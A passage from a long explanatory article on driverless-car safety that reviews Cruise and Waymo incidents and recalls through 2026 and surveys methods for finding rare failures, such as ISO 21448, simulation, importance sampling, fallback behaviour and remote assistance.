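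Most updates change only part of the software, so a developer can reasonably give some weight to the miles driven by earlier versions. But counting them in full assumes that the new version has introduced no new dangers. Repeating the same tests after every update only partly checks this assumption. *Efficient Black box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that developers can end up fitting the software to a fixed set of scenarios and gain false confidence. How much the old miles should count depends on what changed and how well the engineers understand the effects of the change, and they can't learn either from the mileage.

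## What driverless fleets have met since 2018

Finding and fixing problems works well only if each fix covers more than the case that revealed the problem. Companies that have removed the operator from the car have since produced some evidence on whether fixes do this, much of it in recall filings. When a developer decides that a software mistake is a safety defect, it must file a recall with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. The cars rarely go to a garage, since the company usually owns them and sends them new software, often before it files.

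### Cruise's two collisions in 2023

On March 23, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus made up of two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise said the car's sensors had detected both sections as the bus pulled out ahead, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section instead of the rear section directly ahead, and the car braked too late. Nobody was hurt. Cruise changed the software within days and recalled 300 cars.

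Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, and Cruise's cars had followed many of them safely. The mistake resembles the one in Tempe, because in both cases the software had good information about where an obstacle was but gave more weight to an assumption about how it would move.

The second collision, which was much worse, happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it gets the car out of traffic, but here the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning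 a safer place to stop, injured the woman further.

Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. It told NHTSA that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without anyone behind the wheel, so test driving would probably not have revealed the problem. But a person ending up under the car is a foreseeable result of hitting a pedestrian, so somebody could have asked what the car should do then.

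Neither fix was tested much. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the dragging, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about it. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's towed pickup, utility pole and gates

Waymo's first three recalls involved physical objects that its cars hit at low speed.

| Recall | Situation | Software's mistake | Harm | Fix |
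|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 444 cars | A pickup in Phoenix, towed backward and at an angle across two lanes | Mispredicted the pickup's path because it was pointing a different way from the tow truck | Two cars damaged | Better prediction for towed vehicles |
| June 2024, 672 cars | A utility pole in a Phoenix alley, standing at road level with no curb around it | Rated a collision with the pole as unlikely to do much damage | One car damaged | A higher damage rating for poles, and changes to the map |
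| May 2025, 1,212 cars | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Sometimes failed to avoid them | 16 minor collisions | New software, in place by the end of 2024 |

The pickup is the best example of a truly odd object. Vehicles usually travel in roughly the direction they face, so it is reasonable for a prediction program to rely on that. Poles and gates are ordinary, although a pole is less ordinary when no curb marks the edge of the road.

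These fixes seem to have worked, since Waymo's later recalls over school buses, floods, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals concern other faults. But this is fairly weak evidence that the pickup fix worked. A car may not encounter another truck towed backward at that angle for years, so the new software has had few chances to fail.

### Stopped school buses

School buses are a better test because cars meet them every school day. When a bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

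According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars began to break this rule after a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had already designed the system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the system classified it as blocking the bus. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behavior until an apparently unrelated improvement made it conflict with the rule about school buses.

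Waymo's monitoring detected the first known violation on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past it. Engineers noticed that such events were increasing and identified the cause in October. They sent a fix to the whole fleet between November 5 and November 17, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo responded fairly quickly, but NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other cases.

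The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to review video from cameras on its own buses, FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports. By November 20 the district had found 19 violations by Waymo cars, about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year, none of which its bus drivers had reported. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, complained that five had happened after the company said on November 5 that it had updated the software. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about four hours every morning and another four every afternoon until it could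 guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Waymo refused because it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In early December the district tried to help Waymo by providing a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, told School Transportation News that district staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's engineers asked, but that Waymo's cars still committed two or three more violations afterwards (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

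Waymo described the session as a "data collection of various light patterns", in a statement Koopman quotes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Such data could help if the software was failing to recognize the buses' signals. It would help less if the car recognized the signals but drove on for another reason, and a parking lot is a poor place to reproduce traffic that might cause that.

The next violation that investigators described in detail had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane Austin street, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly stopped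 and checked with a person, but the person's answer was wrong, so the repair of the August fault could not have prevented this violation.

There may also have been other causes. The August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, but the district's videos show violations from the first week of classes in August. A few cars could have received the release early, which might explain those cases. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars did not stop at all, whereas the recall describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off again. It looks as though what the district treated as one problem, cars passing stopped school buses, was several problems for Waymo's engineers, and repairing one did not repair the rest.

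#### Did the fix work?

It helped, according to the district's figures. The total rose from 19 on November 20 to 24 by mid-January, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by early March. That is a large drop from 1.5 a week, even allowing for the winter holiday. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes another case on March 25. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

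NHTSA is less satisfied, and in November 2026 it opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to review whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. Most of the Austin incidents took place before then, so many of the later ones probably happened in other cities or are missing from the district's public figures. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

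The fix may have reduced violations even if most of them came after it, because the later period may include far more driving. Suppose the faulty software ran for 13 school weeks at 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA's count then covers 37 more school weeks at an average of 3 million. That is 26 million miles before the fix and 111 million after it. If the fix cut violations per mile by 70 percent, about 56 percent of all violations would still come after it. These numbers are guesses, and NHTSA may have stopped counting earlier. But they show that both sides could be right, because Waymo's cars could pass buses less often per mile while children still see it happen.

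Human drivers also pass Austin's buses illegally. The buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car on January 12. Waymo accounts for well under 1 percent of the total, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing its share of the traffic. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, complained that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

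Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether the fleet counts as thousands of drivers or as one. Violations per mile is the better measure of how much danger the cars add for children. But for judging whether Waymo can find and remove a fault, the fleet is effectively one driver, since every car runs much the same software. The fleet received at least 25 tickets for the same offense in one school year.

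### The collision with a student in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says that she got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign and quickly crossed between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the curb with minor injuries.

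Like Herzberg, the pedestrian was crossing midblock, but this time the software braked for her. Waymo said the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had with an attentive human driver.

The comparison assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, and children and a crossing guard were nearby. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would investigate whether the car had used appropriate caution in those conditions. A car going 12 mph needs half as much room to brake as one going 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed before any child was visible, because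 children are likely to be getting out of a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. Until they do, it is reasonable to say that the software reacted quickly and to leave open whether it should have avoided the need to.

### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

Road construction is another ordinary situation in which Waymo has had to correct its cars' behavior more than once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways, once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' detection of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

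Waymo said that in the May incidents its software might have failed to recognize the construction zone or might have given more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, in which one reasonable rule overrode a more important one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and sent out software that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

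Despite the fix, Waymo reported eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In another incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company soon stopped using freeways nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars and still had no final remedy by the end of November. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, but people work on foot in those lanes. Waymo filed a second recall on the same day as the first because its cars sometimes did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand, a fault it had already fixed.

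On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars out of more places and weather conditions where a fast road might flood, while it worked on a final remedy.

Waymo shrank the operational design domain in both cases. This is probably the most dependable fix at short notice, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But the software's weakness remains, and may matter again when the company lifts the restriction, as it did after June.

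### When many cars make the same mistake

If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Two Waymo cars hit the towed pickup in Phoenix within minutes of each other, and seven cars drove between the cones in the Bay Area on a single day.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 cars pass a closed lane and each has a 1 percent chance of entering it. If their mistakes are independent, one car will enter on average, and the chance of seven or more entering is below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 1 closure in 100 confuses every car, so all 100 enter, and the rest confuse none. The average is still one car per closure, so yearly averages would look the same in both cases, but the worst day would be far worse in the second.

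The clearest example, which did not involve a crash, came on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went out. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and it said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes requested a remote check of what they had detected, and with so many signals out at once, the requests arrived faster than people could answer them. Cars waited in intersections and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. It later updated the fleet's software to account for regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross more decisively.

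One dark traffic signal is an ordinary event that the cars could handle, and the system for double-checking worked when few cars needed it. The company seems to have missed what would happen when hundreds of cars needed it at once. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this, however many miles it drove.

A stationary driverless car can also cause harm by blocking emergency vehicles. After a mass shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, and the ambulance had to take another route, The Texas Tribune reported. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials said the delay did not significantly affect patient care.

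### The comparison with human drivers

Crash figures suggest that driverless cars are less dangerous than these incidents can make them seem. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, in addition to its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, according to Rivers.

Waymo produces these figures itself. It counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and compares them with police crash data from the areas where it operates. It adjusts the human figures for the streets its cars use and for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Those adjustments are reasonable, but they leave room for judgment, and Waymo has an interest in the result. The 68 percent reduction that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found is smaller, but it comes from an independent source.

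The figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes is based on few events, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but there is little doubt that Waymo had fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo's human benchmark for Atlanta is 0.22 serious crashes per million miles. If that rate applied everywhere, human drivers would have had about 60 over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer would be 3. A count of 3 could easily change by chance, but even its 95 percent upper limit, about 9, would be roughly 85 percent below the human total.

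Death rates are harder to compare. At the 2013 American death rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have about a one-in-five chance of recording one death or none, and a fleet half as dangerous would have about the same chance of recording three or more, so the count can't reliably distinguish the two. It also includes crashes that better driving software could hardly have prevented. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car and killed a person in another vehicle. The low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, but only if Waymo's serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than human drivers' serious crashes.

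The crash figures also leave out most of the failures described here, because a car that passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks an ambulance isn't counted unless it hits something. When Austin's school district complained, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did. This was relevant to the cars' overall safety, but it did not answer the complaint. No Waymo car had hit a child at a school bus, so the crash figures contained almost no information about how likely that was.

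### Rare objects, ordinary situations and new combinations

Few of these incidents involved a rare object. The pickup towed backward was one, and the utility pole standing at road level might count as another. Cruise's two collisions involved familiar things in new combinations. In one, the rear section of a bus hid its front, and in the other, another car had knocked a pedestrian into the road. The power cut likewise combined many dark signals with a limited number of remote assistants.

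Most of the others were ordinary situations that the software handled badly. Any developer would list school buses, road construction, gates, and police directing traffic before sending a car onto the road. Waymo's software already had rules for some of these situations, including school buses and dark traffic signals. The trouble often came from how one rule interacted with another rule, a later update, or a person's answer, which a list of situations would not show.

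The fixes that appear to have held best are also the ones least tested on the road. Problems with school buses and closed lanes recurred after fixes, while the problem with the towed pickup did not. This doesn't show that fixes work better for strange objects, because cars meet ordinary situations every day and may not meet a strange one again for years. School buses and closed lanes are common enough to test the fixes fairly. The school bus fix seems to have reduced the problem without ending it, and the cars were entering closed lanes again within about four months of returning to the freeway.

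## How engineers look for rare situations and plan for those they miss

Waymo found most of its cars' faults after the cars had made mistakes in traffic. Developers can also look for dangerous situations before their cars encounter them, and can design the cars to act cautiously in situations the developers miss. The Tempe crash is a useful test of both approaches because the NTSB's timeline is detailed enough to work out roughly what most of these methods would have done.

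### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working, so it is little help in understanding the Tempe crash, where no component failed. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough. It distinguishes two kinds of weakness. A "performance insufficiency" is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. An "insufficiency of specification" is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as a road sign they left out. Neither causes harm until a "triggering condition" on the road exposes it.

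In the Uber crash, Herzberg's crossing was the triggering condition. The car's unstable labels were probably a performance insufficiency, while the rule that discarded tracking history and the lack of a midblock crossing goal for pedestrians were specification insufficiencies.

The standard also sorts driving situations into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

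| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to reduce the risk from known hazards (Area 2) and unknown hazards (Area 3). They can deal with a known hazard by changing the system or restricting where it operates. They have to discover an unknown hazard first, which moves it into Area 2.

Whether a situation is hazardous depends on how the car responds. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step out between two parked cars, which becomes a hazardous scenario only if the automated vehicle behaves hazardously in it. Uber trained its operators to expect midblock crossing, but that alone doesn't put it in Area 2, because the same crossing can be in Area 1 for one car and Area 2 for another.

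Uber may have thought that midblock crossings were in Area 1 (known and not hazardous), because its software could predict some of them from a pedestrian's movement. A crossing by somebody the software kept reclassifying was probably in Area 3 (unknown and hazardous). A few runs on Uber's closed course, with a dummy pushing a bicycle in the dark, might have moved that scenario to Area 2 (known and hazardous) before March 2018.

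Uber could not have followed the standard before the 2018 crash, because ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full one in June 2022. The standard also applies to systems in series-production vehicles, so it might not have covered a prototype anyway. Its main benefit in Tempe would have been to make somebody responsible for checking which pedestrians the software handled badly. There is little evidence that following the standard prevents crashes. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 research papers on the subject, but nobody seems to have compared the crash records of developers who follow it and developers who don't.

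Area 3 is the hardest to assess. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria they have set. One example target from ISO is an endurance run of a set length with no hazardous behavior, which again raises the question of how many miles are enough.

### Simulating and collecting rare scenes

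A simulator can repeat a rare situation thousands of times without endangering anyone, but its usefulness depends on which part of the car it tests. Some simulators give the planning software a list of objects with their labels and positions. Uber's software might well have passed a midblock crossing test there, because the simulated pedestrian would have been labeled a pedestrian in every reading, and the software could predict the path of a consistently labeled pedestrian from her velocity. A simulator would have to include the classifier's mistakes to reproduce the Tempe failure.

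Newer simulators generate sensor data. Waymo (2026) describes a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces matching camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange its road users, or replay a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had acted differently. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected. Because Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of videos, the model can generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as ones with a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

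A simulator of this kind could have helped in Tempe, since it can show a classifier a person walking a bicycle at night, in many positions and under many street lights. Someone would still have had to request that scene, and the generated lidar readings would have had to be realistic enough to confuse the classifier in the same way. Waymo gives no figures for how much the model has improved its driving.

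Waymo's examples from February 2026 also included a flooded cul-de-sac. In April, one of its cars drove onto a flooded road. The two scenes differ considerably, and Waymo doesn't say whether it trained or tested the car on floods like the generated one. But the incident suggests that being able to generate a type of scene is far from enough to fix the car's behavior in it.

Developers also collect recordings of real rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (2025) presents 4,021 short segments from Waymo, about 12 hours of driving, showing situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving. A rare scene often has more than one acceptable response, so the dataset scores a driving model using people's ratings of possible paths. This is fairer than measuring how far the model's path is from the one the original driver took. However, the test still uses recordings, so other road users don't react to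 the model's decisions.

### Searches that steer toward failure

Random simulation, like test driving, is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a car fails once in 100,000 situations, nearly all the computing time goes to simulating successes. Engineers therefore use the result of each run to choose more dangerous conditions for the next.

One technique, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Suppose one simulated crossing in 10,000 ends in a collision. The program runs 1,000 crossings, keeps the riskiest tenth, creates variations on those, and repeats the process. After four steps it has reached events with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, using roughly 4,000 runs. The same number of random runs would most likely produce no collisions. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar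 techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

Researchers had mostly tried such searches on simple driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested two such searches on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 meters, the typical error along the road was 2 meters.

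| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | None |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6 percent |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1 percent |

In adaptive stress testing, a program learns by trial and error which position errors cause a crash, and earns a higher reward for more probable errors. Diffusion-based sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, then uses it to produce new ones. Both methods first used 1,000 training runs that the table does not count, so the saving over random testing is smaller than the table suggests.

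The searches chose errors to cause collisions, so neither percentage measures how often the truck would fail on the road. Adaptive stress testing had the higher percentage but isn't clearly better, because it tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly and relied on much less probable errors. The diffusion method produced only nine collisions, but they were more varied and realistic. In five of them, the truck could still have braked in time, so those collisions point to faults in the planner that engineers can fix.

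This is good evidence that searches can find failures that random testing misses, even in a planner that already works well. By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15 percent in that scenario. The searches showed that the rate isn't zero, but not where in that range it lies.

The same search would have missed the Tempe fault if it had varied only Herzberg's apparent position. If engineers had also let it vary her label, it would probably have quickly revealed that relabeling her made the software discard its record of which way she was walking. A search can find a bad combination of variables that nobody suspected, but only among the variables engineers include.

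### Importance sampling

Searches like these find failures but don't measure how common they are. Importance sampling can estimate their frequency by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur in real driving, then correcting for the oversampling.

Suppose 1 percent of the crossings a car meets are difficult, such as someone pushing a large object in the dark. The car fails in 2 percent of the difficult crossings and in none of the ordinary ones. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 crossings. The engineers don't know this rate, but they know that 1 percent of crossings are difficult. They have time for 1,000 simulated tests.

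| | Random tests | Half the tests on difficult crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult crossings | About 10 | 500 |
| Ordinary crossings | About 990 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 0.2 | 10 |
| Weight of a failure in a difficult crossing | 1 | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Weight of a failure in an ordinary crossing | 1 | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Likely estimate of the failure rate | 0 | 10 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002 |

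The weight is a situation's share of real driving divided by its share of the tests. Difficult crossings are 50 times as common in the targeted tests as on the road, so each failure at one counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The random tests would have an 82 percent chance of finding no failures, and engineers would need about 50,000 random tests to see ten failures.

The ordinary crossings still matter, because a failure in just one of those 500 would raise the estimate from 0.0002 to about 0.0022, eleven times as high. Engineers who tested only the crossings they already thought dangerous would miss that failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by always drawing a share of the tests from normal conditions, which also keeps any single failure from having an enormous weight.

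The researchers tried the method on a simulated car following another. A simplified model, which assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s², had marked certain combinations of speed and distance as safe. The researchers then reduced the braking to 3 m/s² and measured how often the "safe" combinations led to a collision. Running 100 times as many tests made the estimated limit on the failure rate about 10 times as tight with ordinary random testing and nearly 100 times as tight with importance sampling. This case favored importance sampling because the failures were all close to the edge of the supposedly safe region.

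The correction also requires engineers to know how common each situation is on real roads. If difficult crossings make up 3 percent of the total instead of 1 percent, the same test results mean three times the failure rate. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that testers of autonomous systems rarely have this information. DNV, which worked on the car-following study, adds in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the simulator must represent the real system well enough.

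Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have used importance sampling to estimate how often its software mishandled people with bicycles, but only if somebody had already thought of testing such cases. The method is more useful for measuring dangers that engineers already suspect than for finding new ones.

### Driving models that reason in words

Another approach is to build a car that can work out what to do in a scene it wasn't trained on. Some recent driving models include a language model that describes the situation and reasons about it before choosing a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that such a model planned up to 12 percent more accurately in challenging cases than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it had 25 percent fewer close encounters with other road users and left the road 35 percent less often.

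A model like this might have described Herzberg as a woman walking a bicycle across the road, instead of classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". But a good description helps only if the car acts on it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that current models, tested on rare driving scenes, often planned one action in words and carried out another. When the two disagreed, the written plan was usually right, and driving generally improved when the researchers made the car follow it. The developers of Alpamayo-R1 had trained their model to reduce this mismatch, and improved its consistency by 37 percent.

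The models seem to encode more information about rare scenes than they use when driving, which is encouraging. However, the evidence comes from simulations and recorded scenes, and close encounters fell by only 25 percent.

### Avoiding anything solid

Developers will miss some situations no matter how well they search, so a car also needs rules that work when its software can't identify an object. The simplest rule is to avoid hitting anything solid, however the software classifies it.

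Uber's software had a weak version of this rule. It treated an unidentified object as an obstacle only if it was already in the car's path, which may be too late for someone walking toward the lane. A useful rule has to account for how the object is moving. The straight-line calculation from Herzberg's positions predicted a collision nearly four seconds ahead without identifying her as a person, so this method would probably have prevented the crash more directly than any other discussed here.

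Other incidents also suggest a need for a general rule. Before the crash, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit a bent bicycle-lane post partly in its lane, according to the NTSB. Waymo's cars had similar collisions with gates and chains. These incidents show that cars hit solid things they should have avoided, but they don't show how well the rule would work. Uber's replay of the crash doesn't either, because the revised software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian from early on.

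Automated cars have difficulty judging what is solid and where it is going. Steam from a manhole or a drifting plastic bag can look like an obstacle, and a car that braked hard for each one would have the false-alarm problem that led Uber to delay its braking. Some false alarms are necessary, since a system that never brakes unnecessarily will sometimes fail to brake when it should. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of ISO 21448, includes an example of how to set an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking.

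### Recognizing an unfamiliar input

A car could also drive more cautiously whenever its sensors detect something unlike its training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but causes more false alarms.

Because unfamiliar scenes are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 scenes in a million are truly unfamiliar. A sensitive detector catches 95 of them but also reacts to 1 percent of the familiar scenes, which is about 10,000 false alarms. With a much stricter threshold, it might cause only 100 false alarms but miss 40 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.)

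The better setting depends on what the car does after an alarm. Ten thousand alarms in a million scenes would be intolerable if each caused an emergency stop, but might hardly bother anyone if the car only eased off the accelerator.

A detector might not have reacted to Herzberg, because a person, a bicycle and a dark street are each familiar. But the software kept reclassifying her, which was another sign of trouble. It had changed her label twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. If the car had responded to the second change by slowing gently, at 2 m/s², less than a third of the braking that Uber allowed, it would have reached her path about 1.3 seconds later than it did, at about 20 mph. At her walking pace, Herzberg would have been about 7 feet farther on by then, just beyond the car's lane.

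This rough calculation assumes that she kept walking at the same speed. It also depends on how often labels change for harmless objects, which the NTSB doesn't report. If every roadside bush changed its label twice, the car would drive very slowly through Tempe. Still, the response could have been very mild, and the software would not have needed to classify her correctly.

The general method remains unproven. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident on edge cases, and thinks the problem of getting them to detect when their interpretation is unreliable is far from solved. Detecting a danger also doesn't guarantee a safe response, since the car at the flooded road in April detected it and went ahead anyway.

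### Reaching a minimal risk condition

When a car can't safely continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition. Federal guidance had included the idea since September 2017, and Arizona adopted it in an executive order on March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. According to the NTSB, developers testing cars with nobody inside had to declare that their vehicles could reach such a condition. The state had no process for checking these declarations. Uber did not have to submit a declaration because its cars carried an operator.

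A declaration would have made little difference in Tempe. Arizona's definition of a minimal risk condition applied when a failure left the driving system unable to drive, and Uber's system reported no failure. ISO's definition is broader, because the car may also fall back to that condition after it detects a weakness in its design or potentially hazardous behavior. But the car still has to detect the problem, and Uber's software found nothing wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact.

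The usual minimal risk condition is a stop, which would have been a good choice on North Mill Avenue but can be dangerous elsewhere. On a 65 mph freeway, traffic approaches a stopped car at 95 feet per second. A car that stops on a railroad crossing, in rising water or in front of a fire station may face or cause more danger than one that keeps moving slowly. Pulling over avoids some of these problems, but Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

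A car therefore needs to compare several options, such as stopping at once, stopping at the roadside, or continuing at low speed to the next safe place. The best choice depends on its surroundings, such as whether somebody is under the car or a fast truck is behind it. But a car that has to fall back on one of these options may have incorrect information about its surroundings. A reasonable compromise is to set some responses in advance, such as never moving after a possible collision with a person until somebody has checked. Cruise adopted such a rule, but too late to learn how well it worked on the road.

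### Remote assistants

A person might be able to handle a situation that the car can't. Koopman considers remote assistants essential to driverless taxis, except within very narrow operating limits, and rejects the idea that they only give optional advice. He thinks their safety depends on four requirements.

**The car's software must detect when it needs human help.** It won't request help if it makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. Uber's software predicted that the object would stay out of the car's path, so nothing would have triggered a request.

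**The assistant must understand the scene.** A live view may not show enough. Koopman gives two examples: a pedestrian on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit, and a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier. The assistant may have to review what happened before the call or find out whether something is under the wheels.

A remote assistant needs enough time and control of the car to act. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or more, and even then company policy may prevent the assistant from moving the car.

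Companies must limit errors by the remote assistants who answer questions from their self-driving cars. If an assistant gives the wrong answer about whether a light is red, the car can't be expected to detect the mistake. Koopman recommends training, qualifying and monitoring assistants. These measures matter because even a sensible, timely question can get a wrong answer, as happened when a Waymo assistant said that a stopped school bus had no active signals.

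It seems too broad to say, as Koopman does, that every self-driving incident in the news is in a sense a failure of one of these four requirements. In Tempe, the car detected Herzberg only 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so even a perfectly timed request for help would have reached a remote assistant too late. Remote help suits a car that is already stopped or can safely wait, but it can't replace braking.

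Staffing is another problem. If a fleet of 1,000 cars averaged one request per car each hour, and each request took a minute, about 17 assistants would be busy at any time. If a power cut made every car request help once every five minutes, the fleet would need 200. San Francisco's power cut produced a similar surge, and Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one.

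The main evidence that remote assistance works is that driverless fleets that use it have good crash records. Those records are useful, but they can't separate the assistants' contribution from the software's. A better measure would be how often cars failed to request help when they should have, and how often assistants gave wrong answers.

### Stating what remains unknown

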